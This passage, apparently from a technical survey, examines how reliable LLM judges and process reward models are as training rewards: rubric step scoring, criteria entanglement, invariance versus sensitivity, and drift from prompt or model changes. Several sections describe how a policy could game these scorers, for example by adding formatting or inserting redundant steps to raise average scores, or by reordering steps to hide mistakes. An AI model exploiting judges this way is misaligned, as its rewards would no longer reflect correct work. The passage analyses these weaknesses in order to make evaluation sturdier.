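Xie and colleagues also narrow the criteria, but their rubric judge reads the complete solution, along with the problem, the final answer and a list of rubric items. When linking items to steps, it enters 0 for an item that concerns the whole solution and −1 for an item with no relevant step.

GPT-5 writes the rubric for each problem after comparing correct and flawed solutions. A rubric has at most eight items, including one for the final answer. Each of the others covers a step that a good solution should contain, a common mistake, or an especially good idea. The prompt for writing rubrics rules out checks on headers, markup and other formatting, so no item gives credit for a bulleted list.

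Each type of item has a fixed total score, divided equally among the items of that type: 0.8 for expected steps, −1.0 for common mistakes and 1.0 for good ideas. If the paper order's rubric had two expected steps, "calculates 14 × 12 = 168" and "adds delivery to reach $188", each would be worth 0.4. The corrected step 3 would earn 0.8 and the original step 3 would earn nothing.

The training system then rescales the reward for step 3 relative to the rewards for the third step of other attempts at the same problem, as GRPO does for whole attempts. It adds the result to the advantage from the final answer, but only for the words in step 3. This assumes that steps with the same number do similar work. If another attempt multiplies in step 2 and only states a conclusion in step 3, the system is comparing rewards for different tasks.

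A contradiction between steps is also hard to assign to one step. The outdated figure in step 4 conflicts with step 3, so a judge could reasonably attribute the fault to either step or to the whole solution. The reward formula covers only numbered steps, so a fault attributed to the whole solution apparently wouldn't reduce any step's reward.

Rubrics can also penalise a valid solution that uses a different method. For example, a model could subtract the delivery charge from the budget and compare the remaining $180 with $168. This is correct, but it would fail the second item above because it never calculates the $188 total. Xie and colleagues give GPT-5 several independent solutions to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that less common approaches may still be missing. They also note that a policy could combine several operations in one step, which would make the scores less precise.

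In training, they compared these step rewards with a single reward for the whole response, using the same rubrics and the same judge. With an 8-billion-parameter policy, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 72.5% with step rewards and 69.0% with the single reward. With a 32-billion-parameter policy, it was 75.8% and 73.1%. The judge read the whole solution in both cases, so the gain came from how the system turned the judge's verdicts into rewards, not from showing the judge less of the solution.

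### Do judges keep criteria apart?

Restricting a judge to named criteria works only if the judge scores each one separately. Early evidence suggested that judges couldn't do this reliably. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 short texts, such as summaries and paraphrases. Each edit was meant to make the text worse on one criterion and leave most others unaffected. Human annotators checked a sample to confirm which of 11 criteria each edit should affect.

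GPT-3.5 lowered its scores for many criteria that the edits shouldn't have affected. Spelling mistakes reduced its grammaticality score by 3.65 points, as intended, but also reduced simplicity by 1.30 and coherence by 1.16. Adding a false fact reduced non-contradiction by 3.68 points and fluency by 2.80, although the sentences still read smoothly. Other edits had almost no effect on the scores they should have lowered. Changing the order of the sentences reduced coherence by only 0.15 points, and deleting a sentence reduced informativeness by 0.11.

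GPT-4 responded better than GPT-3.5 to relevant edits but was worse at ignoring irrelevant ones, especially grammatical and factual errors. Telling the models to use only the stated criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Having them list problems before scoring or check their own evaluations didn't solve the problem either. When Hu and colleagues removed the criterion from the prompt, scores still fell for the same kinds of error, so this sensitivity seems to come from how the models judge text by default.

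These models are several generations old, but later judges have shown a related problem. Li and colleagues call it criteria entanglement bias, a form of the halo effect described earlier. They edited texts to exploit it and again counted how often the score rose past a threshold.

| Judge | Creative writing, unedited | Creative writing, edited | Role-play, unedited | Role-play, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
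| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 29% | 15% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 22% | 4% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 38% | 15% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 34% | 13% | 21% |

The effect was weaker in role-play for all five judges when measured as the rise over unedited texts, and GPT-4o-mini's rate fell. Li and colleagues attribute this to the role-play rubric, which scores each criterion independently. The texts and thresholds also differed, so the rubric may not fully explain the difference. The essay audit provides more direct support, because scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the halo between scores.

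Besides taking more computation, separate calls can lead a judge to report faults that don't exist. Li and colleagues also tested how many faults a judge could find in role-play dialogues containing up to 20. When the judge assessed all the criteria together, it found no more than about 15. Assessing one criterion at a time removed this limit, but the judge then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. A damage check that did the same would penalise harmless edits. Running it on both drafts and penalising only new faults should help, provided that the judge reports the same nonexistent faults each time.

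Hiding part of the text wouldn't solve the confusion that Hu and colleagues found. Showing the judge only one sentence prevents distractions from the rest of the text, but if that sentence contains a false fact, the judge still sees the error when scoring fluency.

### Scoring single edits

None of the studies above scores the same revisions both from the complete drafts and from the edit alone, with criteria suited to it. Such a test would need revisions with known effects, including real repairs, cosmetic changes and repairs that break a later step. The case for scoring only the edit therefore relies on indirect evidence, some of which suggests that focusing on the edit isn't enough.

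*Scoring Edit Impact in Grammatical Error Correction via Embedded Association Graphs* (Xiao, Wang and Lan, 2026) had language models rank the individual corrections within each of 50 English sentences by importance. Each sentence had at least three corrections, and every model ranked them under three personas: a general assistant, a strict linguist concerned with grammar and structure, and a writing coach concerned with clarity and natural phrasing.

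Kendall's tau measures agreement between the personas as the share of pairs they rank in the same order minus the share they rank in the opposite order. Tau was 0.671 for Qwen3-8B, 0.675 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.599 for GPT-4o. With no ties, a tau of 0.675 means that two rankings agree on about 84% of pairs, and 0.599 means about 80%. With only three corrections to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers tau from 1 to 0.33.

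Xiao and colleagues take this as evidence that the rankings are too sensitive to the prompt. However, the personas had different priorities. A linguist should rank a missing verb ending above a better choice of adjective, and a coach might reasonably do the reverse. So part of the disagreement comes from judges applying different criteria. The edits were small and clearly marked, but the term "importance" didn't specify what they were important for.

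The same paper reports a more encouraging result on a narrower task, in which Qwen3-8B labelled each edit as either a necessary correction or an optional improvement. On 100 sentences in Chinese and English, its labels matched those of human experts with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.81. This can't be compared directly with the tau values, which measure agreement between prompts rather than agreement with people. Still, choosing between two defined categories leaves less room for interpretation than ranking by importance.

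Edits can also depend on one another, so Xiao and colleagues merge edits that belong together, such as the two halves of "look forward", before scoring them. To score an edit, they remove it from the fully corrected sentence and measure how much less fluent the result is, using a language model's word probabilities instead of a judge's verdict. On English sentences with human corrections, merging raised the share of necessary corrections ranked above optional ones from about 83% to 86%, with Qwen3-8B labeling which corrections were necessary.

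The paper order example has the same problem. A full repair changes $178 to $188 in step 3 and "$22 below $200" to "$12 below $200" in step 4. If a judge scores only the first change, the solution contains two different totals. If it scores only the second, step 4 claims that $178 is $12 below $200. Each edit alone seems to make the solution worse, so the judge has to score them together to give the repair any credit.

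## Do unrelated edits move scores, and do relevant edits?

If a judge gives a score of 6 out of 10 to every draft of the paper order, the bulleted list in step 1 doesn't change the score, which is correct, but neither does the correction in step 3, so a policy can't learn anything from the scores. This judge has an invariance (S) of 1 and a sensitivity (R) of 0.

Chen and colleagues prove that neither measure limits the other by constructing a judge for any chosen pair of values, s and r. This judge keeps its original verdict with probability s after an unrelated edit and changes it with probability r after a relevant edit. Because the two rules apply to different edits, s and r can be set independently. No real judge works this way, but the construction shows that high invariance does not guarantee any particular level of sensitivity, however many kinds of unrelated edit the test includes.

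High sensitivity alone is just as easy to misread. A judge that decides by tossing a coin changes its verdict after half of all relevant edits, which would give it higher sensitivity than six of the seven judges that Chen and colleagues tested. But it changes its verdict just as often after unrelated edits, so its invariance is only 0.5. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reports that real judges can have a milder form of this fault when their instructions are edited.

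Chen and colleagues advise against merging the two measures into one number. A plain average gives 0.5 both to a judge that never changes its verdict and to one that always does. Subtracting the rate of change after unrelated edits from the rate after relevant ones, R − (1 − S), works better because it gives 0 to both of those judges and to the coin toss. It still loses information, since the pairs (0.9, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.6) both give 0.2.

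### Setting a pass mark

When a judge returns a score, the results of both tests depend on the pass mark. Suppose a judge gives the original paper order 6, a draft with only the bullets 7, and a draft with only the correction 9. With a pass mark of 8, only the correction changes the verdict, so the judge passes both tests. With a pass mark of 7, the bullets change it too. With a pass mark of 10, all three drafts fail, so the correction doesn't change the verdict even though it raises the score.

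Each judge has one (S, R) pair for each pass mark. Comparing two judges at arbitrary pass marks can make the worse one look more sensitive, so Chen and colleagues chose a pass mark for each judge that kept its invariance at 0.90 or above.

### Edits to scientific claims

The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. In the claim "The coating may reduce rust on steel", a scope edit might change "steel" to "metals", which widens what the claim covers. A strength edit might change "may reduce" to "reduces", which makes the claim more certain. If the evidence supports only the original claim, either edit should change the verdict. The unrelated edits changed a sentence's layout, formality or clause order.

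One model wrote the edits. A model from a second family checked, among other things, that the facts hadn't changed and the length was similar. The judges came from other families, so no judge scored edits written by a model from its own family.

Three annotators judged whether each edit should change the verdict. Each read all 478 pairs of sentences with the evidence, without knowing which sentence was the edit, and marked whether either one claimed too much. Any two annotators agreed on 85.2% of pairs on average. Edits stayed in the study only if most annotators agreed with their intended effect, which left 246 of 288 relevant edits and 96 of 190 unrelated ones.

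An earlier version of the study shows why people had to check the edits. It kept a relevant edit only if a model classified the edited claim as broader, and the model rejected all 12 of the verified strength edits it was given. Each time, its response identified the change but described it as unimportant. Relying on that model would have removed the edits that models tend to miss and made the judges look more sensitive than they were.

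### Padding and elaboration

The study originally included two more kinds of unrelated edit. Padding lengthened a sentence without adding anything, and elaboration added a phrase describing something already named. Chen and colleagues excluded both because they had decided in advance to drop any kind on which annotators agreed less than 75% of the time. Agreement was 68.9% for padding and 40.4% for elaboration, compared with at least 97.1% for the three kinds they kept.

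Part of the problem was that the model writing the edits padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which sound empty but assert something that the evidence doesn't support. For 67.4% of the items in a first batch of 46, most annotators thought that the edit had changed the claim. Asking the model to avoid such phrases didn't work, but automatically checking for a fixed list of them cut the share to 10.9%.

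Agreement still stayed low because the annotators disagreed about what counts as a change. One thought that a more precise description altered the claim, and marked 32 of the 46 new items on that basis. The other two almost never did. The same question could arise in the paper order if the policy changed "14 boxes of paper" to "14 boxes of paper, the white A4 kind". This leaves the arithmetic the same but adds the A4 size, which was not in the problem.

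Excluding these edits was reasonable, but it removed the two kinds that lengthen a text. Length is one of the features most often suspected of influencing judges, so the invariance figures below may be too high for judges scoring work of varying length.

### What the seven judges noticed

On average, the judges had an invariance of 0.945, meaning they rarely changed a verdict when they shouldn't have. Their average sensitivity was 0.319, meaning they missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed the verdict.

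| Edit | Kind | Items | Share of verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 31 | 0.445 |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 25 | 0.445 |
| Present one observation as a general rule | Scope | 26 | 0.358 |
| Widen the population | Scope | 34 | 0.299 |
| Remove a condition | Strength | 33 | 0.379 |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 49 | 0.235 |
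| Remove a hedge ("may") | Strength | 48 | 0.210 |
| Reorder clauses | Unrelated | 22 | 0.084 |
| Change the level of formality | Unrelated | 54 | 0.053 |
| Change the layout | Unrelated | 20 | 0.029 |

Removing a hedge was the relevant edit that judges missed most often, but it still changed the verdict far more often than any unrelated edit did. The judges were therefore responding to the content of the claims, though only weakly. The next table shows that they differed a lot.

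| Judge | Invariance | Sensitivity | Same grade when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 68% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 97% |

Llama 4 Scout behaved much like the judge that always gives 6. It was highly repeatable and almost perfectly invariant to unrelated edits, but it missed more than nine in ten relevant edits. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, gave an item the same grade twice only 41% of the time, even at temperature 0, so some of its sensitivity could be chance. But its verdict changed after only 8.3% of unrelated edits, so random variation probably didn't push many grades across the pass mark.

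The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table. The highest and lowest invariance figures differ by only seven of the 96 unrelated edits. GLM 4.7 Flash gave most grades too rarely for the study to use them. That left two usable pass marks, so there may have been none that gave it lower invariance and higher sensitivity. All seven judges are also among their developers' smaller, cheaper models. The study doesn't test a frontier model, which might notice much more.

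If the two measures are independent, averaging repeated calls or combining several judges could make verdicts steadier without making them more sensitive to relevant edits. Chen and colleagues predict this but haven't tested it yet.

### Scope and strength

The judges detected 38.3% of scope edits and 26.2% of strength edits, a gap of 12.1 percentage points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9). All seven judges detected scope edits more often, though Llama 4 Scout's gap was only 0.3 points. The gap was about the same on the items where all three annotators agreed. Chen and colleagues had predicted a gap of 33 points and said they would treat anything below 10 points as a refutation, so the observed gap was slightly too large to refute their hypothesis.

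The size of the edits doesn't explain the gap between scope and strength edits, since both typically changed a sentence's length by about 5%. Judges gave slightly better grades to longer sentences. Scope edits tended to lengthen a claim, so this would have made overreach harder to notice in scope edits than in strength edits.

The division between scope and strength may not be the right one. Removing a condition counts as a strength edit, but judges noticed it more often than two of the four kinds of scope edit. Chen and colleagues afterwards tried a different grouping of the seven kinds of edit, which accounted for 50% of the variation between kinds, compared with 40% for scope and strength. Judges also missed added intensifiers more than three-quarters of the time, even though an intensifier is a visible word. That doesn't fit the reason Chen and colleagues had for expecting judges to miss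 strength edits, which was that a deleted hedge leaves no visible trace.

These were single sentences from scientific writing, and the paper gives no separate results for the four domains it covers. The sentences resemble some steps more than others. For example, an agent looking for a bug might write "the log suggests that a file is missing", and a revision might change "suggests" to "proves". The results suggest that a judge could easily miss that change. They are weaker evidence about arithmetic, where the policy's stated confidence doesn't affect whether a product is correct.

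### Edits to whole answers

Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) had already measured both properties on whole answers in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, although Chen and colleagues describe sensitivity as untested in judges. The 2024 study used 2,400 edited answers. In 494 of them, the edit introduced a reasoning error, such as a wrong calculation or a miscopied number. Another 516 edits were harmless. The table shows how GPT-4-Turbo responded when it scored each answer alone.

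| What the prompt asked for | Harmless edits: score unchanged | Reasoning errors: score changed | Factual errors: score changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score | 83% | 78% | 33% |
| An explanation and a score | 71% | 75% | 46% |
| The same, with a rubric | 96% | 67% | 27% |
| The same, with a named criterion | 96% | 57% | 26% |

The judge detected reasoning errors much more often than factual ones, which is encouraging for step scoring in mathematics. Adding a rubric made it less sensitive to harmless edits, but also less sensitive to errors. On reasoning errors, the subtraction described above gives 0.61 for the plain score and 0.63 with the rubric, so the rubric changed the balance between the two measures without making the judge much better overall. The rubric prompt also used a scale of only three points, which leaves less room for any edit to change the score, and a five-point scale helped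 slightly.

When the judge compared the original and edited answers side by side without an explanation, it preferred the original in 64% of pairs with a reasoning error and 48% of pairs with a factual error. It missed more reasoning errors than when it scored each answer alone, but fewer factual errors.

The judge sometimes described an error in its explanation without lowering the score. For training, this is no better than missing the error, because the policy receives only the score. GPT-4-Turbo is several generations old and also wrote the original answers and most of the edits, so its rates are a poor guide to current judges. The trade-off between the two measures is more likely to hold for them.

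*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of test on more recent judges and concludes that layout changes disrupt scoring more than paraphrasing does. Four judges gave the expected score for an average of 60% of paraphrased student essays, but for only 35% to 53% of student essays with altered spacing or indentation. This seems to contradict the small effect of layout that Chen and colleagues found.

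However, they gave the expected score for only 37.5% of unchanged essays. Each test had about ten essays, and a score counted as a failure whenever it differed from the expected one, even if the judge had given the original essay the same score. The low figures could therefore come from inaccurate or unstable scoring rather than sensitivity to layout. *reWordBench* (2025) provides broader evidence that harmless changes can affect scores. It found that leading reward models were brittle under edits that should have preserved the meaning or the ranking, though it used a model to write some paraphrases and checked only a few of them by hand.

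Dev and colleagues also edited the transcripts of agents carrying out harmful requests, which is closer to editing steps. A model changed selected messages so that 16 transcripts violated the rubric, and people corrected most of the results. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each detected 14 of the 16 violations, while Claude Opus 4.5 detected 11. When messages were instead edited to satisfy the rubric, Gemini accepted 12 of 16 transcripts and the other three judges each accepted 15. The judges gave one verdict per transcript, so the test doesn't show whether they could identify the edited messages.

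### Padding and reordering steps

The most direct evidence on steps comes from process reward models. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) had Llama 3 70B write five solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. In half the solutions, the model then introduced an error near the middle and carried it through to a wrong answer. After filtering, 4,687 solutions remained.

The study edited the solutions in three ways. It inserted redundant steps that summarised the work so far, reordered steps that didn't depend on one another, and added words such as "clearly" and "obviously". None of these edits should change whether the solution is correct. In the paper order, for example, reordering could put the delivery charge before the price of the boxes, but it couldn't put step 4 before step 3, because step 4 would then have no total to compare with the budget.

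Shihab and colleagues measured how strongly each model's scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer, before and after the edits. They also counted how often an edit raised a solution's score by more than 10%. The table includes a general-purpose model, Llama 3 8B, which they prompted to return 1 if every step was correct and 0 otherwise.

| Scorer | Original correlation | Fall after redundant steps | Fall after reordering | Scores raised by redundant steps | Scores raised by reordering |
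|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompted | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | – | – |

The models had different weaknesses. Redundant steps raised almost half of Qwen's scores, while reordering did more damage to Math-Shepherd and Skywork. RLHFlow seems robust because its scores had little to do with correctness even before the edits. Words such as "clearly" had little effect on any model, and no correlation fell by more than 0.020.

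### Averages and redundant steps

Some of these effects come from the way the study combined step scores. Each process reward model's score for a solution was the average over its steps. If a solution has k steps with average score r̄, and an edit inserts m steps with average score r_ins, the solution's score changes by

m / (k + m) × (r_ins − r̄).

Suppose a model scores the four steps of the paper order 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, for an average of 0.7. Adding two redundant summaries that score 1.0 each raises the average to 0.8, even if the original steps' scores don't change, because the false product's 0.1 now counts for a sixth of the average instead of a quarter. If the solution's score were its lowest step score, the summaries would leave it at 0.1. If each step received its own reward and the training system added them up, the summaries would add two points to the total.

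A rise in the average therefore doesn't show that a scorer rated any of the original steps differently. A stricter test would compare the score of step 3 before and after the summaries were added, but Shihab and colleagues don't report scores for single steps. Averaging alone can't explain the drop in correlation, though. If all solutions had the same number of steps and all the summaries scored the same, averaging would compress every score equally and leave the correlation unchanged. The drop must come from differences in length, in how the models score the summaries, or in how the summaries affect the scores of later steps.

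Whether adding a redundant step is an unrelated edit also depends on the criterion. PRMBench counts redundancy as a fault, so a scorer that follows its rules should lower the score. Raising the score is a mistake whether or not the criterion penalizes redundancy. Similarly, adding "clearly" has no bearing on whether 14 × 12 is 168, but Chen and colleagues would count adding a similar word as a relevant edit if it made a claim more confident than its evidence supports.

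The figures for reordering probably overstate the problem. Three annotators checked 500 edited solutions and found that 11.3% of the reordered ones no longer made sense, compared with 3.6% of those with redundant steps. The study removed these faulty edits, but similar ones probably remain among the solutions the annotators didn't check, and a lower score for those is justified. Two of the three reordering methods were also designed to expose a weakness, since they moved the highest-scoring step to the front or back.

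Shihab and colleagues' plot of Math-Shepherd's scores shows that reordering steps raises the scores of wrong solutions and leaves those of right ones mostly unchanged, although they explain the effect as random noise that weakens the correlation. By their formula, the noise would need about 1.8 times the variance of the original scores to explain the drop in Math-Shepherd's correlation. The pattern in the plot is worse for training than random noise, because a policy could learn to hide mistakes by changing the order of its steps.

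The prompted judge lost much less of its correlation than most of the trained models, which is encouraging for judges that assess steps directly. However, it gave one verdict on the whole solution, so redundant steps could not raise an average step score. Its correlation could also stay steady while individual verdicts changed in both directions.

These edits test only whether scores stay the same after irrelevant changes. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) also tested relevant edits and found that process reward models' scores barely changed with style, but that the models did not penalise some logical errors.

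### Testing the revised paper order

If the criterion is whether a step is valid, reformatting step 1 should not change its verdict, while correcting step 3 should change its verdict from wrong to right. R counts a change in either direction, so a judge that accepted the incorrect 158 and rejected the correct 168 would be perfectly sensitive by the formula but would train the policy to make mistakes.

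The test also needs unrelated edits that look like the correction, such as changing 158 to 159 or rewriting 14 × 12 = 158 as 12 × 14 = 158. Step 3 is still wrong after either edit, so the judge should still mark it wrong. A judge that reacts to any change in the numbers would pass the test with bullets and the test with the correction but fail this one. Scoring the unchanged step again would show how often the verdict changes by chance.

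Steps raise a problem that single claims don't, because an edit to one step can affect the verdict on a later one. Step 4 states that the total is below $200, and its wording stays the same when the policy corrects step 3. Under the error propagation rule described earlier, the verdict on step 4 should change from incorrect to correct because the step no longer builds on a mistake. If the judge instead assumes that earlier steps are right, step 4 was valid all along and its verdict should stay the same. The developer has to choose between these rules before deciding whether the correction is a relevant edit for step 4.

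A judge can pass both tests and still give scores that are unsafe to use as rewards, because a pass mark can hide score changes that training would reward. The judge that gave the three drafts 6, 7 and 9 passes both tests when the pass mark is 8. But if the reward is the gain in score, adding bullets still earns one point, and correcting the mistake earns three. The policy can add bullets to any draft, including one with no mistake to correct.

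## What happens when the judge's prompt or model changes?

The edits discussed so far changed only the work being scored. A developer can also change the judge by rewording the prompt, revising the criteria or switching to a newer model. Any of these changes can cause the judge's scores for the same work to drift.

### Rewording the scoring prompt

In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) report that after they added one example of a four-point answer to the prompt of a judge used on a financial advice assistant, its scores for unrelated answers shifted. To study such effects, they had five judges score whole answers from 1 to 5 at temperature 0, then changed one part of the prompt at a time. The standard prompt described the scores in ascending order. The variants reversed or shuffled these descriptions, replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman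 numerals, or added a reference answer scored 5. The table shows the share of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers.

| Judge | Reversed order | Shuffled order | Letter grades | Roman numerals | Reference answer added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.6% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 16.5% | 45.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.2% | 30.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.6% | 26.1% | 25.1% | 28.9% | 37.6% |
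| Mistral Small 24B | 31.0% | 28.0% | 25.4% | 21.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.2% | 34.9% | 30.5% | 33.0% | 36.5% |

Most of GPT-4o's changes were small. When the reversed order changed a score, the average difference was about 1.2 points. Some scores would also have changed with no edit to the prompt, because judges aren't fully repeatable even at temperature 0. The study doesn't report how many. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026), which tests judges by reversing the direction of the scale, runs the normal prompt twice to account for this.

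Changing the order or the labels hardly affected average accuracy. GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.567 under the standard prompt and between 0.563 and 0.595 under the four variants. The highest correlation came from the shuffled scale, although Li, Dou and colleagues warn that shuffling tends to make every judge less accurate. They recommend unconventional formats such as a descending scale, but the differences are too small and irregular to justify choosing a format without testing it on the judge that will use it.

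Adding a reference answer gives the judge new information, so some of the changed scores may be corrections. References given a score of 5 in the prompt produced some of the most accurate scores in the study. When the reference was given a score from 1 to 4, several judges tended to score the answer close to it. ExpRL's judge also scores from 1 to 5 against a reference, so how its prompt labels the reference solution could affect its scores.

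### How much of the change comes from wording?

*JudgeSense* separates the effect of wording from ordinary variation. It covers 25 judges and 880 items, and scores each judge as

ΔJSS = JSS_para − JSS_rep,

where JSS_para is the share of items that get the same verdict under two wordings, and JSS_rep is the share that get the same verdict when the wording is repeated. If a judge agrees with itself on 97% of items when asked again and on 90% when asked in different words, rewording costs seven percentage points. The subtraction fails for very noisy judges, which have little agreement left to lose, so the study doesn't interpret results where JSS_rep is below 0.90.

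Rewording the prompt reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them the loss was large enough to matter by the study's threshold. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, came when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. It was still the largest when the ratings were reduced to two categories, so the finer scale doesn't fully explain it. In the other tasks, judges decided whether a statement was accurate or which of two texts was better. These results suggest that a yes-or-no judgment of a step's validity would be more stable than a rating of its quality, though the study didn't test reasoning steps.

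Larger models within a family were no more stable than smaller ones. Li, Dou and colleagues, however, recommend larger judges, partly because Qwen3-32B changed fewer scores than Qwen3-8B. The smaller model may just have been noisier, and only the *JudgeSense* method would subtract that noise.

Two prompts that look equivalent may differ in meaning. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* was withdrawn after review found, among other faults, that one of its prompts reversed the meaning of the answer. As a result, a judge that answered both prompts correctly would have looked inconsistent.

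Averaging repeated calls does not remove the effect of a prompt's wording, because every call shares it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges answered ten questions 20 times under each of two prompts, and for several questions the majority verdict depended on the prompt. The prompt that produced less consistent verdicts also asked the judge to follow step-by-step instructions, so the prompts may have differed in more than wording.

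### Criteria that change during grading

Developers often change a judge's prompt because their own idea of good work has changed. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool for building judges (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). EvalGen suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each one. The user marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those marks.

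In a study by Shankar and colleagues, nine practitioners needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also showed them what their criteria were. Some revised their criteria as they read more outputs and went back to change earlier grades, which the study calls criteria drift. In the paper-order example, a developer might first check only the product in step 3. After reading a draft that corrects step 3 but leaves the old total in step 4, the developer adds a criterion about later steps, and some drafts that passed now fail. The study is too small to show how common criteria drift is, but it shows why a fixed set of human labels may not remain the right target for a judge.

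Later work found a similar problem over longer periods. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) fitted a judge to people's ratings of research ideas, then used it to select new ideas for a second round. People rated the new ideas 0.29 points higher than those in the first round, but their rating of an unchanged control idea had also shifted. Correcting for that shift changed the difference to −0.16 points. The 95% interval, from −0.77 to 0.45, is too wide to rule out a real gain.

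*PromptOps* treats the loss of agreement as a maintenance problem, in which the developer keeps adapting the judge's prompt as new cases arrive. It found that when and how best to revise the prompt depended on the judge model and the budget. Each revision also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones, unless the developer rescores some of the earlier work.

### Three ways a new model can change the scores

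A new model can change the scores even if the prompt and the criteria stay the same. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive sizes of Qwen3 and releases of MiniMax on four judging datasets. Moving to a larger or newer model usually brought no reliable gain. The only upgrade that clearly improved the judge was from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, asked what changes besides accuracy. They model a judge's score for item x as

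s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) is the judge's assessment of the item on each criterion, w is the weight it gives each criterion, b is its general severity, and g turns the result into a score. If only b changes, the zero point of the scale moves. If the weights change relative to one another, some items change rank. If g becomes flat, different items get the same score.

Suppose an old judge and a new one each give five drafts a score out of 10. The old judge's average is 6. The last three columns show three possible new judges, each with an average of 7.

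| Draft | Old judge | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

When the origin has moved, subtracting one point from each new score recovers all five old scores. Developers can find this correction, called recalibration, by having both judges score a small set of drafts. Without it, a developer who scored a first draft with the old judge and its revision with the new one would reward the revision even if it changed nothing.

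When the order has changed, subtracting a point from each new score corrects the average but leaves A with 6 instead of 4 and E with 7 instead of 9. Any formula that gives a higher result for a higher score, however elaborate, keeps A above B, although the old judge ranked B higher. The old scores can't predict the new ones either, because the old judge gave C and D 6 each and the new judge gives them 6 and 9. The developer has to rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one.

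When the judge loses resolution, recalibration gives every draft a 6. The average is right again, but E and A have the same score. The developer shouldn't use this judge unless a different prompt restores the differences between scores.

### Three model updates and 348 proposals

Zhang and Yang tested three updates to the judge on a fixed set of 348 machine-learning research proposals, adapted from conference submissions that reviewers had scored for soundness and whose faults they had identified. They used 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 clean and 12 flawed, and the other 300 as the main pool. The judges were open models whose weights stayed fixed throughout the study.

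The researchers preregistered each of the work's six stages separately, fixing its settings, prompts and analysis code before generating any of its scores. They later made 17 documented amendments, which added tests but didn't redefine a main measure after they had seen its result.

Developers often assume that newer judges are stricter. The table gives the size of each shift in standard deviations (SD) of the scores. Turnover is the share of the top 30% of proposals that differs between the two versions, and Kendall's tau measures how closely their rankings agree.

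| Update | Shift on anchors | Shift on pool | Kendall's tau | Top-30% turnover | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 39% | 26% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59% | 86% |

Qwen comes closest to shifting every proposal's score by the same amount. A correction fitted to 40 proposals from the pool typically removed about three-quarters of the average shift. But even a correction fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of the individual shifts by less than 8%, so recalibration left most of the changes to single proposals in place.

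The evidence for the direction of Gemma's shift is only suggestive, because the interval for the pool includes zero and the anchor result was not significant after correction for multiple testing. The average shift is small because large changes in opposite directions partly cancel. The new Gemma was 0.80 SD stricter than the old one on the third of proposals that reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they rated highest. The new Gemma therefore ranked the proposals differently, which was probably an improvement, because its scores correlated at 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness scores, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges.

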